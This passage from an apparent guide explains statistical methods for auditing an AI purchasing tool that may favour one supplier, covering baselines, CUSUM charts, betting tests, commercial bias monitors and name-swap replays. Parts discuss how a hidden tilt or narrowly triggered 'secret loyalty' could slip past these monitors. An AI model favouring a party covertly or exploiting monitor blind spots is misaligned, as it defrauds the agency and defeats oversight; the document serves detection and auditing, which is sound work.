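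The IRS might have audited Black claimants more often because they underreported more tax. Ordinary audits couldn't settle this, since they only cover people the IRS has already chosen. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns for research, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014, to measure underreporting independently. Among claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often.

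They then simulated different rules for choosing which claimants to audit, while keeping the total number of audits the same.

| Which returns the IRS audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual choices for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
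| Largest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the IRS is looking for. If it wanted to find the most unpaid tax, it would audit Black claimants less often than others, because the largest sums come from business owners who hide income, who are disproportionately not Black. If it looks for wrongly claimed credits, it audits Black claimants more often. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so the researchers inferred its target from public documents and from how closely the last row matches its actual choices. That target may have an ordinary administrative reason, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants.

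A purchasing office faces the same choice when it defines merit. V might deserve 17% of recommendations based on purchase price, but 23% based on cost over ten years. If the office announced that it wants the lowest cost over ten years, a tool that gives V 23% is not favouring it. If the office announced that it wants the lowest purchase price, the monitor should use 17% as the standard, even if V's supporters later make a good case for durability.

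The random audits are also worth copying, because they gave the researchers a standard that the selection software hadn't influenced. The purchasing office could get a similar standard by making blind second decisions on randomly chosen purchases.

### Before and after a dated change

Suppose the tool's developer updates the model on 1 July, and V's share of near-ties rises from 20% in June to 30% in July. A sister office buys the same goods from the same five suppliers but still uses the old version, and V's share of near-ties there stays at 22%. The monitor subtracts the second change from the first, a method economists call difference-in-differences: (30 − 20) − (22 − 22) = 10 points. If V had cut its prices in July, its share should have risen in both offices. If its share there had risen from 22% to 28%, only 4 of the 10 points could be attributed to the update.

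The method assumes that V's share would have moved by the same amount in both offices if the update hadn't happened. The monitor can partly check this by seeing whether the two shares moved together in earlier months. The assumption fails if something else affected V's share in one office at the same time, such as V opening a warehouse nearby. If the update came with a new system prompt, the method can't separate their effects. It also measures only what the change added, so it misses a tilt that was already there or one that grows slowly with no clear start date.

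V's rivals in the same office make a poor comparison because they lose whatever share V gains. If V gains 10 percentage points, its four rivals lose 2.5 each on average, and subtracting their change from V's gives 12.5, which overstates V's gain. A supplier in a market where V doesn't compete, such as catering, avoids this problem, but its share won't reflect prices in V's market. V's share in an office still using the old version of the tool is usually a better comparison. The agency can create this comparison by installing each update in half its offices a month before the rest, preferably choosing the offices at random.

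*Grand corruption and government change* (Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas, 2019) used the 2010 elections in Hungary and Britain, when the centre-left lost power in both countries, as the dated event. The study covered about 21,000 central government contracts from 2009 to 2012 but left out the year after the elections, because tenders begun under one government can end under the next. A purchasing office should likewise leave out any purchase that was under way during an update to the AI tool.

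They predicted the value of each company's contracts from its earlier success and from government spending in its main market. A "surprise winner" won less than predicted under the old government and more under the new one, and a "surprise loser" did the reverse. They then checked whether these companies had won tenders with many red flags, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline.

Researchers concluded that favoured companies held 50–60% of the market in Hungary, against around 10% in Britain. In Hungary, the surprise losers' contracts had more red flags under the old government, and the surprise winners' contracts had more under the new one. The surprise winners in Britain showed no such pattern. The two percentages may not be fully comparable, because the Hungarian figure appears to include all surprise winners and losers, while the British figure appears to include only those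 that also had unusual red flags.

The red flags were essential because surprises alone were common, accounting for 378 of the 573 companies in Hungary (66%) and 722 of the 1,294 in Britain (56%). Roughly half of all companies would do better than predicted in one period and worse in the other by luck alone. A monitor who flagged every supplier whose share shifted after an update would also mistake luck for favouritism, though on a smaller scale. The significance test in the next section deals with luck, but the monitor should also look for a second sign, such as whether V's gain is confined to near-ties.

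Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas acknowledge that an innovative newcomer can look like a favoured company, and that a company with friends in both political parties would look stable. A supplier that both the old and the new model favour would also look stable.

Közgép, a Hungarian construction firm owned by a school friend of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, became the largest recipient of government contracts after the 2010 election. The two men fell out publicly in autumn 2014, and the company's success collapsed. A better product might explain the rise, but it is hard to see how it could also explain the fall.

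### Which cases to count

A party's share depends on the denominator, which is the set of cases counted. If the tool only ranks bids, the monitor can use the purchases in which V was an eligible bidder. That set is too narrow if the tool also screens bids or helps write the requirements.

Suppose the tool drafts the requirements and, in 50 purchases a month, requires a five-year warranty that only V and W offer. In those 50, V now has one rival and wins half. In the other 450, V wins its usual fifth.

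| Baseline counted from | V's fair number | V's actual number | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders who met the final requirements | 25 + 90 = 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Suppliers who could have met the need | 10 + 90 = 100 | 115 | 15 |

The first row would clear the tool, because the ranking was fair. The second row shows the same excess of 15 a month as in the original example. The right row depends on whether the office needed the warranty. Requiring one may be reasonable for a laboratory bench but probably isn't for folding chairs.

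Corrupt officials have long steered contracts by limiting who can compete for them. *Uncovering High-Level Corruption* (Fazekas and Kocsis, 2017) defines corruption in purchasing as an unjustified restriction of access to contracts to favour one bidder. One of its two measures, applied to 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries, was how often only one company bid in a market that should have had competition. A Hungarian official told Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas that the ministry had chosen an adviser for the official's agency, and that the adviser wrote the specifications to fit one company. The official said the agency noticed this only when it awarded the contract.

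Journalists reported that Elios, a street-lighting company owned by Orbán's son-in-law, had won 19 tenders in a short time. It was the sole bidder at least eight times, although there were 10 to 12 experienced suppliers. A monitor who based Elios's expected share only on the companies that bid would have set it at 100% in those eight tenders.

The purchasing office can guard against this by keeping a count for each stage:

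1. List the suppliers who could meet the need, using a register or the bidders in similar purchases over the past two years.
2. Count how many of them could meet the requirements as drafted.
3. Count how many bid, and how many of those survived the tool's screening.
4. Count how often each of the survivors was recommended.

If V's share jumps between the first two steps, the monitor should look at the drafting. For each unusual requirement, the monitor can note which suppliers it shut out and whether a person or the tool proposed it. Some requirements will suit V by chance, and others should suit W or X about as often. A run of requirements that suit only V is a reason to investigate.

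A denominator can also be too wide. If the office counted every furniture company in the country, V would look favoured just because it bids. The agency should therefore write down who counts as a possible supplier before anyone sees V's results, and the supplier of the tool should have no say in that decision.

Unlike procurement, policy advice has no list of bidders. When a tool drafts three options for a minister, its answer doesn't show the options it left out. The monitor has to find them elsewhere, for example in the responses to a public consultation, and count how often each party's preferred option reaches the minister. This baseline will be rough, because some proposals deserve to be left out.

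### When the estimates disagree

The three estimates often differ, and the differences can help locate the cause. Suppose V has received 115 recommendations every month since the tool's launch. Its past share gives a baseline of 115 and shows no excess, but the choice model, with weights from the published criteria, gives 100. Either the tool has favoured V from the first day or the model omits one of V's strengths. A name swap can help decide which.

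If the estimate for V is 100 based on its past share and 115 based on the choice model, V's bids probably improved or the office bought more of what V does well. But if V's rise began on the day of an update and didn't occur in the sister office, the monitor should suspect the choice model and first check whether the tool's own scores are among its inputs.

For routine monitoring, the office can use past shares as a simple monthly check and the choice model as its main baseline, since only the model can both allow for better bids and detect bias that was present at launch. The office should report a range for V, for example 97 to 104, by recalculating the baseline with other reasonable weights and categories. If V's 115 is above the whole range, the choice of weights and categories can't explain the excess, though luck still might. If the range runs from 95 to 118, the office can't tell from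 the records whether V was favoured, and it needs better data on the bids before it counts anything else.

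## Testing the record for a tilt

With a baseline share of 20%, Supplier V should receive 100 of the 500 recommendations in a month, but it receives 115. A fair tool could produce that result by chance, just as a fair coin can land heads 58 times in 100. The monitor needs a test that distinguishes a tilt from chance, and needs to know in advance how many cases it will require.

### One supplier named in advance

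The simplest test divides V's excess by the amount that a fair tool's count typically varies:

z = (x − n·p₀) / √[n·p₀·(1 − p₀)]

Here n is the number of eligible cases, x is the number in which the tool recommended V, and p₀ is V's baseline share. For one month, z = (115 − 100) / √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 15 / 8.94 = 1.68. Analysts usually work at the 5% level, accepting a 5% chance of flagging a fair tool. At that level, they flag a tool only if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so one month of V's results isn't enough. After three months at the same rate, V has 345 of 1,500 recommendations, and z = 45 / 15.49 = 2.90. A fair tool would produce a count at least that far from the expected 300 only about four times in a thousand.

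A second formula gives the number of cases to collect:

n = [a·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The share under the tilt, p₁, is 0.23 here. The number a is 1.96 for the 5% level, and b is 0.84 for 80% power, where power is the chance of detecting a real tilt. The calculation is (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.421)² / 0.03² = 1.138² / 0.0009, or about 1,440 eligible cases. The invented office makes that many purchases in just under three months. With one month's cases, the test would detect the tilt only about 40% of the time. Raising the power to 90% takes about 1,950 cases, or four months.

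This test checks for a shortfall as well as an excess, so it can also reveal a party the tool avoids. A test for an excess alone would need only about 1,140 cases.

The monitor should report the likely size of the tilt along with z, because the agency's leaders will find a dollar range easier to act on than a z of 2.90. After three months, V's estimated excess is 45 recommendations, with a 95% range of 13 to 77. At $80,000 a purchase, between about $1 million and $6 million may have gone to the wrong supplier that quarter.

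Both formulas assume that decisions are independent. If a department orders the same chair ten times in one day and the tool gives the same answer each time, those ten orders should count as one case or slightly more.

### Many parties at once

Suppose the log contains 200 suppliers and the monitor tests each at the 5% level. Even if the tool is fair to all of them, about ten will look suspicious by chance and come under review despite having done nothing wrong.

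The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 suppliers, each is tested at the 0.025% level and flagged only if z exceeds 3.66 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false flag across all 200 below 5%. With 3.66 in the second formula, detecting V's tilt requires about 3,680 cases instead of 1,440, which takes the office over seven months.

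The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of parties tested. Testing a short list of 20, of the kind the agency fixes in advance, takes about 2,720 cases, or five and a half months. Going from 20 to 200 parties adds only two months.

Another approach, false-discovery control, limits the proportion of flagged parties that are innocent. It starts from each party's p-value, the chance that a fair tool would produce a count at least as far from the expected one. The monitor sorts the parties from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each rank its own limit, which is the rank times 5% divided by the number of parties. Here are the first four of 200 in an invented month:

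| Rank | Party's p-value | Limit (rank × 0.05 / 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 0.00100 |

The monitor finds the last party in the list whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that party and everyone above it. This flags three parties if nobody further down the list qualifies. Bonferroni would flag only the top party, because it applies a limit of 0.00025 to every p-value. With the monitor's method, no more than 5% of flags should be false on average. This guarantee doesn't strictly cover rival bidders, because one supplier's gain is another's loss, so the monitor should check the rate of false flags by simulating a fair tool.

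False-discovery control suits the regular count of everyone in the log, because a flag there leads only to closer testing. The Bonferroni correction is better for the short list, where a flag may lead to an investigation.

A tilt toward a small supplier takes longer to detect under either method. Suppose a supplier should win 4% of near-ties and the tool raises its share by half, to 6%. Detecting that rise takes about 850 near-ties, roughly six times as many as detecting the same proportional rise for V.

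### Testing only the near-ties

The 350 purchases with a clear winner provide no evidence of a tilt toward V, but they add random variation that hides the excess. If the monitor excludes them, 150 near-ties remain. The tool recommended V in 45 of these, where 30 would be fair, so z = 15 / √(150 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 15 / 4.90 = 3.06. With all 500 purchases included, the same 15 extra recommendations gave a z of only 1.68.

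In the near-ties, V's share rises from 20% to 30%. Detecting that rise requires (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.458)² / 0.10², or about 140 near-ties, by the sample-size formula. That is roughly the number that arise in a month.

| Parties tested | Level for each party | All purchases needed | Near-ties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,440 (2.9 months) | 137 (0.9 months) |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2,720 (5.4 months) | 254 (1.7 months) |
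| 200 | 0.025% | 3,680 (7.4 months) | 342 (2.3 months) |

If the tilt were a third as large, with V winning 35 near-ties a month, the monitor would need about 1,170 near-ties, or eight months' worth. With 20 parties on the list, it would need about 2,200, or nearly 15 months' worth.

This test depends on finding the near-ties without using the tool's own scores. Suppose the tool adds two points to V's score because of its name, and the monitor defines a near-tie as a gap of two points or less. Take 40 purchases in which V was truly between 0.5 and 1.5 points ahead of or behind its best rival, and should have won half. With the bonus, V wins all 40. But in the 20 it deserved to win, the tool's scores now put V between 2.5 and 3.5 points ahead, so the monitor no longer counts them as near-ties. Instead, it counts purchases in which V was truly between 2.5 and 3.5 points behind and still lost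 despite the bonus. If there are also 20 of those, the monitor finds 40 apparent near-ties, of which V won 20, and concludes that the tool is fair.

The monitor can instead use the merit values from the choice model, and might treat bids as tied when they are within 0.2 of the best one, the value of a 1% lower price. Two officials who haven't seen the tool's ranking can check that margin on a few dozen files. If they often disagree about the winner, the bids are probably close enough to count as ties. The monitor must fix the margin before seeing who won, or it could keep adjusting it until V looked guilty or innocent.

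A margin that is too wide delays detection. If a third of the supposed near-ties really had a clear winner, V's excess would shrink from 10 points to 6.7, and the test would need about 300 cases instead of 137. The wide margin wouldn't produce more false alarms, provided that the mistakes were unrelated to V and the baseline allowed for them.

Many near-ties are between two bids rather than five, and V can benefit only when its bid is one of them. Suppose V was in 60 two-way ties in a month. Without a tilt, it would be expected to win 30. If it wins 45, its share is 75% instead of 50%. About 30 two-way ties are enough to detect a shift of that size. With so few cases, the monitor should calculate exact probabilities, because the z-score is only an approximation.

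The clear-winner purchases are still useful as a check. If V's excess is just as large there, the baseline is probably wrong.

### Why not repeat the test every month?

An office that wants an early warning might test V every month. If it tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level, a fair tool has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Testing all the cases collected so far is less risky, since each month's data include the previous month's, but the chance of a false alarm still grows with each test. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test repeatedly so that they can stop a trial as soon as a drug is shown to work. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, repeatedly testing accumulating data at the 5% level gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. The chance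 approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

If the office tested only on dates set in advance, a tilt that began the day after a quarterly test would go undetected for three months. Two kinds of method let the monitor check the record after every case.

### A chart that adds up the evidence

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running score of the evidence that a tool is unfair. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues report in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM Control* that the chemical company DuPont has run more than 100,000 of these charts daily.

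To build one for V, the monitor compares how likely each result is under the tilt and without it:

- When the tool recommends V, the score goes up by ln(0.23 / 0.20) = 0.1398.
- When it recommends anyone else, the score changes by ln(0.77 / 0.80) = −0.0382, so it goes down slightly.
- The score never falls below zero.
- The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 4.

The first six purchases might go like this:

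| Purchase | Tool recommends | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0 − 0.0382, raised to zero | 0 |
| 2 | V | 0 + 0.1398 | 0.1398 |
| 3 | W | 0.1398 − 0.0382 | 0.1016 |
| 4 | V | 0.1016 + 0.1398 | 0.2414 |
| 5 | V | 0.2414 + 0.1398 | 0.3812 |
| 6 | Z | 0.3812 − 0.0382 | 0.3430 |

In a typical fair month, with 100 recommendations for V, the changes add up to −1.31, so the score is usually near zero. With 115, they add up to +1.36 and the score climbs. The score can't fall below zero, so two fair years can't build up a negative balance that would hide a later tilt.

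Two approximations show what the threshold h achieves:

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / d₀

cases to detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / d₁

Here d₀ is the average fall in the score per case under a fair tool, before applying the floor, and d₁ is the average rise under the tilt. With unrounded weights, d₀ is 0.00262 and d₁ is 0.00272. For h = 4, the formulas give about 19,000 cases (just over three years) between false alarms and about 1,100 cases (a little over two months) to detection. The true figures are probably a few per cent higher, because the score usually lands slightly above 4.

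Raising the threshold to 5 would almost triple the time between false alarms, to about 54,000 cases, and delay detection by only about 360 cases. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

An average wait of three years can mislead, because many false alarms come much sooner. By the same approximation, the first has about a one in four chance of arriving within a year. In *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, Crowder (2023) designed such charts for components at Sandia National Laboratories and used the median wait instead of the average for this reason.

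Simulation gives a firmer answer, and *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes a simple procedure. For the purchasing office it would work as follows:

1. Simulate a year of 6,000 purchases with a fair tool, in which V wins each with a probability of 20%.
2. Run the chart without a threshold and note the highest score it reaches.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
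4. Choose the threshold that only 5% of the simulated years exceed.

That threshold would be about 5.75 by the approximation, and detection would take about 1,750 cases. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes free software that can also find the threshold, given a chosen risk of false alarm over a set period, such as a year of operations at a hospital.

The chart works best when the monitor updates it after every case. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that this detects a change in a proportion substantially faster than grouping cases into periodic samples. A chart restricted to near-ties is faster still. Its steps are ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.405 and ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.134. With a threshold of 5, it detects V's tilt after about 140 near-ties and gives a false alarm about once in three years.

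The monitor can also give each case its own baseline. Hospitals do this because some patients are much sicker than others, and *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* sets out the formula they use. If V's fair chance in a case is p, and the tilt multiplies its odds by Q, the score changes by −ln(1 − p + Q·p), plus ln(Q) if the tool recommends V. For V's tilt in near-ties, Q is 1.71. When V has a 20% chance, the formula gives 0.405 for a win and −0.134 for a loss, as above. When V has by far the best bid and a 95% chance, another win adds only 0.02, so deserved wins barely affect the chart.

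According to Saccucci and colleagues, DuPont usually started its charts at half the threshold to catch problems present from the outset. If the purchasing office started its chart at 2 after each model update, it would detect a tilt that came with the update after about 690 cases instead of 1,110. The average wait for the first false alarm would fall only from 19,000 cases to about 17,200.

Each party needs its own chart, and 20 charts produce 20 times as many false alarms as one. Adding ln(20), or about 3, to the threshold roughly offsets the increase, but detection then takes about 2,200 cases. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) adapts false-discovery control to large sets of charts, which would suit an audit office that watches hundreds of parties.

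There is a precedent for such charts in government in England's health service. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has generated monthly alerts on deaths at hospital trusts for 122 diagnoses and procedures, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The system's own team says it was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

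There is less evidence from AI tools. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) applied a CUSUM chart to drift in a model's fairness, but the drift was simulated. The same statistics apply whether a surgeon or a language model produced the results, though a baseline share for V is probably harder to establish than an expected death rate.

An alarm means V's share has probably risen, though the cause may be temporary. Crowder's chart for an electronic part raised an alarm when four parts failed within a run of 61, but the problem did not persist and the overall failure rate was well below the target.

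### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. If V's lawyers may challenge a finding, the agency may want a test whose total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the results or when they stop.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built such a test for comparing how a model treats two groups. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each result before seeing it. Adapted to V's baseline, her money changes like this:

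new money = old money × [1 + λ·(X − 0.20)]

X is 1 if the tool recommends V and 0 if it doesn't. She can change the stake, λ, from case to case, but must set it before she knows the result. If V's true share is 20%, the bet is fair, so no way of setting the stake can make her richer on average. Her chance of ever turning her $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Whenever she reaches $20, the monitor can reject the claim that the tool is fair.

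With a stake of 0.1875, each recommendation of V multiplies her money by 1.15 and each recommendation of a rival multiplies it by 0.9625. The CUSUM weights come from the same two ratios, 0.23 / 0.20 and 0.77 / 0.80. When the tool has the tilt toward V, she reaches $20 after about 1,100 cases on average, about as fast as the chart signals.

With a fixed stake, she loses money for as long as the tool is fair. After one fair year, her dollar has shrunk to a tiny fraction of a cent, and if the tilt began then, she would need about 14 months to reach $20. Chugg and colleagues avoid most of this problem by setting each stake from earlier results, so that she bets little until a pattern appears. They prove that when drift starts late, the time needed to detect it, counted from when it starts, is of the same order as if it had been present from the beginning. The office can also start a new game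 with a fresh dollar after every model update, although each new game carries its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test on each new batch sometimes detected unfairness sooner, but only at settings that gave false alarms more than half the time. Correcting the ordinary test for repetition made it slower than the betting method in nearly every comparison. The researchers used standard research datasets and models they had trained themselves, so the experiments support the statistics but provide little evidence of how an agency would cope with a messy log.

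The method can also allow for doubt about the baseline. If V's fair share might be 20.8%, the sceptic bets on X − 0.208, and a tool that gives V 20.8% no longer earns her anything. The test then takes longer to detect a tilt because it counts only the excess above 20.8%.

When several streams of cases need watching, the simplest approach is to run one game for each and raise the target. With 20 streams, the target becomes 20 / 0.05 = $400. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studied two alternatives, averaging the players' money and multiplying it together. Averaging is never slower than the $400 rule, because one player with $400 is enough to bring the average of 20 players to the original target of $20.

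Multiplying works best when many streams share the same small tilt, as might happen if 20 offices used one model. Suppose the model raised V's share by 1 point in each office. An ordinary test would need about 12,700 purchases to detect that, which would take one office more than two years but 20 offices together less than six weeks. Multiplying works badly if only one office has the tilt, because the other 19 players' losses outweigh the winner's gains. Bharti and colleagues therefore recommend a test that balances the two methods. Its alarm shows that something is wrong in at least one stream, and the monitor then has to check each stream to find out which.

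The office could use a CUSUM chart on near-ties for routine monitoring, since it responds quickly to a new tilt. The agency could reserve a betting test for a formal finding, because its 5% guarantee is easier to defend.

### What commercial drift monitors measure

Several companies sell software that monitors deployed models for bias. An agency may already have such software, but its default settings are unlikely to reveal a tilt toward a supplier.

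Amazon's SageMaker Clarify calculates a fairness measure over a window of recent cases and compares it with an allowed range. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example with a two-day window and a range of −0.1 to 0.1. The measure, DPPL, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. To avoid alerts caused by chance, the tool calculates a confidence interval and sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the range.

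Suppose the purchasing office entered V's bids as one group and its rivals' bids as the other. V's bids succeed 23% of the time and its rivals' 19.25%, a difference of 0.0375, so the tilt would stay within the range indefinitely. In near-ties alone the difference is 0.125, just above the range's limit of 0.1. But a two-day window contains only about ten near-ties, and it would take about 2,000 to give even a 50% chance that the interval would lie entirely above 0.1. The office could set a narrower range and a longer window, but only if it knew they were needed.

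IBM's monitor comes closer to a name swap. According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, it runs every hour on the latest records. It changes the group recorded in each one, for example from female to male, and sends the altered records back through the model. It reports bias if the monitored group gets favourable outcomes less often than the reference group by more than a set threshold. If the office entered V as the monitored group, V's advantage would produce a score above 100% but no finding of bias. To detect that advantage, the office would have to enter V as the reference group and its rivals as the monitored group. A supplier's name also appears throughout its bid, so changing one field wouldn't hide it.

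DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* describes a similar product that tracks bias over time for each protected feature, such as sex. These monitors don't estimate how often V deserved to win or separate near-ties from other cases. They also assess each time window separately, so a small excess that recurs every month doesn't accumulate as it does in a CUSUM chart.

Amazon closed the wider product, Model Monitor, to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* now points them to open-source tools that compare results for segments such as gender or region against thresholds the customer chooses. An agency with a programmer could make V a segment and add the tests above.

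### Weighting by contract value

A count treats a $5,000 order and a $5 million contract alike. If the tool favours V only in large contracts, V's count may hardly change while a lot of money goes astray. The monitor can weight each case by its value, v:

z = Σ v·(X − p) / √[Σ v²·p·(1 − p)]

Σ means a sum over all cases, and p is V's baseline share in each case. Suppose 15 of the month's 150 near-ties are worth $530,000 each and the other 135 are worth $30,000 each, which keeps the average at $80,000. The table compares V's usual tilt with one that gives V nine of the large contracts instead of three and doesn't affect the small ones.

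| Tilt | V's near-ties | z from the count | z weighted by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points in every near-tie | 45 of 150 | 3.06 | 1.44 |
| Large contracts only | 36 of 150 | 1.22 | 3.82 |

Weighting near-ties by contract value detects a tilt in large contracts that the count misses, but it makes the ordinary tilt harder to detect. When a few contracts dominate the total, the result depends mostly on chance in those few. The effective number of cases is (Σv)² / Σv², where v is the contract value, so the 150 near-ties here are equivalent to only 33 equally weighted ones. Detecting the ordinary tilt with the weighted test would take about 620 near-ties, or four months of records instead of one.

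Running both tests takes little extra effort. If each uses the 2.5% level, the combined risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, and the plain count needs about 165 near-ties instead of 137. With only 15 large contracts, z is a rough guide, so the monitor should check the weighted result by simulating a fair tool.

### What the tests cannot detect

Some agencies make too few decisions for any test of the record. Suppose a ministry awards 30 major contracts a year and nine are near-ties. V would have to win at least five of the nine for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the tool gave V the same 10-point advantage as in the invented office, the ministry would have about a 10% chance of detecting it in a year. Collecting 137 near-ties would take 15 years. For decisions like these, the ministry has to rely mainly on replays, because it can run one case through the tool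 many times.

A tilt can also appear only in rare circumstances, as it would if the tool had a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger. Suppose the tool gives V every near-tie in one type of purchase, which produces three near-ties a month, and treats V fairly in the other 147. V's overall share of near-ties rises only from 20% to 21.6%, and the monitor would need almost three years to notice. If the monitor knew which type to check, one month would be enough, because V has less than a 1% chance of winning all three near-ties under fair treatment. If it had to search 100 types and correct for testing that many, it would need to see V win five in a row within a type, which would take about two months. Searching by purchase type, season and signing official is therefore worthwhile, but it can find a tilt only in circumstances that someone has thought to list.

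If V's 15 extra near-ties a month are spread over three linked firms that should win ten each, testing each firm alone takes about 500 near-ties, but testing them as one party takes 137. Ownership records can identify subsidiaries but not three independent firms that all pay the same consultant. The monitor also can't simply test every combination, because 20 parties form 1,140 possible groups of three.

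More cases reduce the effect of luck but don't correct an error in the baseline. If the fair number for V could be anywhere from 97 to 104 a month, the monitor should test V's count against 104. Detecting a share of 23% would then take about 2,730 purchases instead of 1,440.

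## Replaying cases with the parties' names changed

A name swap compares the tool's choices when the bidders' names are shown with its choices in the same purchases when the names are hidden or exchanged. Unlike the tests of the record, it doesn't depend on an estimate of the share Supplier V deserved.

### The procedure

1. Draw purchases at random from those in which V was eligible, whoever won them. If the monitor drew only purchases V had won, V could only lose ground in the replays, and a fair but slightly random tool would look tilted.
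2. Copy each purchase and hide or exchange the names. Leave the rest alone, including the order of the bids.
3. Run both versions several times on the same model version, settings, system prompt, documents and stored memory. Alternate between them, so that any change at the supplier's end affects both.
4. Record which bid won and which company wrote it.
5. Count the purchases that move toward V when the tool sees the names, and those that move away.

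Each run should be a new session. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent every request with web search off and without conversation history, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. They also set the list of competing brands independently of the models' answers, because a list taken from the answers would leave out brands the models never mention. In purchasing, the log already lists the competitors.

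### The paired test

Suppose the monitor replays 400 purchases.

| | V's bid wins, names hidden | Another bid wins, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| V's bid wins, names shown | 78 | 14 |
| Another bid wins, names shown | 2 | 306 |

V wins 92 purchases (23%) with names and 80 (20%) without. The McNemar test excludes the 384 purchases that came out the same way and uses only the 16 that changed, of which V won 14 only with names and 2 only without. If names made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so z = (14 − 2) / √(14 + 2) = 3.00. An exact calculation is safer with so few changes, and it shows that 16 coin tosses would split 14 to 2, or more unevenly, about four times in a thousand.

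To plan the number of pairs, let t be the share that moves toward V and r the share that moves away:

n = [a·√(t + r) + b·√(t + r − (t − r)²)]² / (t − r)²

As before, a is 1.96 and b is 0.84. If 3.5% of recommendations move toward V and 0.5% move away, n = (1.96 × 0.200 + 0.84 × 0.198)² / 0.03² = 346, or about 350 pairs. The test of the record needed 1,440 purchases to detect the same 3 points. Replaying one batch with names and a different batch without them would take about 2,940 purchases in each.

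The paired test needs fewer purchases because it compares each purchase with itself under a different name. V wins some purchases on price and loses others on delivery. This variation cancels out within a pair but obscures the effect of the name in separate batches.

The same run with hidden names can also be used for every party on the watch list. Testing 20 parties with the Bonferroni correction raises the number of pairs needed to about 660.

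### How often to run each purchase

Suppose the tool's own randomness moves a further 3% of purchases in each direction, so that 6.5% move toward V and 3.5% away. The difference is still 3 points, but the monitor now needs n = (1.96 × 0.316 + 0.84 × 0.315)² / 0.03² = 868, or about 870 pairs. The monitor can measure the randomness beforehand by running unchanged purchases twice and counting how often the winner differs.

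The changes occur only in near-ties, so the monitor can skip the other purchases. That cuts the number of pairs needed from 350 to about 105, or from 870 to about 260 for a very erratic tool. The record test needed 137 near-ties, so the name swap takes more cases than the record test when the tool is very erratic, but it is still worth running because it doesn't depend on a disputed baseline.

Running each version five times and comparing V's share of the runs reduces the random part of the variation to a fifth. Testing the noisy tool then takes about 450 purchases instead of 870, but 4,500 runs instead of 1,740. Repetition therefore helps most when cases are scarce, and an office with plenty of purchases does better to replay more of them once or twice each.

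The "dice roll method" is a protocol for repeating one question many times, much as a gambler might roll a die to see whether it is loaded. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, first recommended fixed numbers of runs, then withdrew them because the figures behind them had come from synthetic data. The revised advice is to start with a pilot of about ten runs per case and calculate:

runs needed = 4 × variance between repeats / variance between cases

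This gives the number of runs needed to tell cases apart reliably. One or two runs were enough across 250 different questions about brands. For five versions of a single question about gifts, the estimate was 56 runs, but there was too little data to settle on any number. For the noisy purchasing tool, randomness contributes 0.060 to the variance and real differences between purchases contribute 0.039, so the monitor would need six or seven runs to identify which purchases V's name affects.

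Żatuchin's company sells a product that uses the protocol, and all the brand data came from the same research group. But the statistical method worked on three outside datasets, where 37 of 39 reliability predictions fell within the margin set in advance.

A ministry with nine near-ties a year can replay each one many times. If V's bid wins 70% of runs under its own name and 30% under another, about 23 runs of each version are enough to detect the difference. This is in line with Żatuchin's simulations of a single question, where detecting a large effect took 15 to 25 runs per version. However, 46 runs of one contract show only the name's effect on that contract. The ministry needs to find an effect in the same direction in several contracts before concluding that the tool generally favours V.

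### What to put in place of the names

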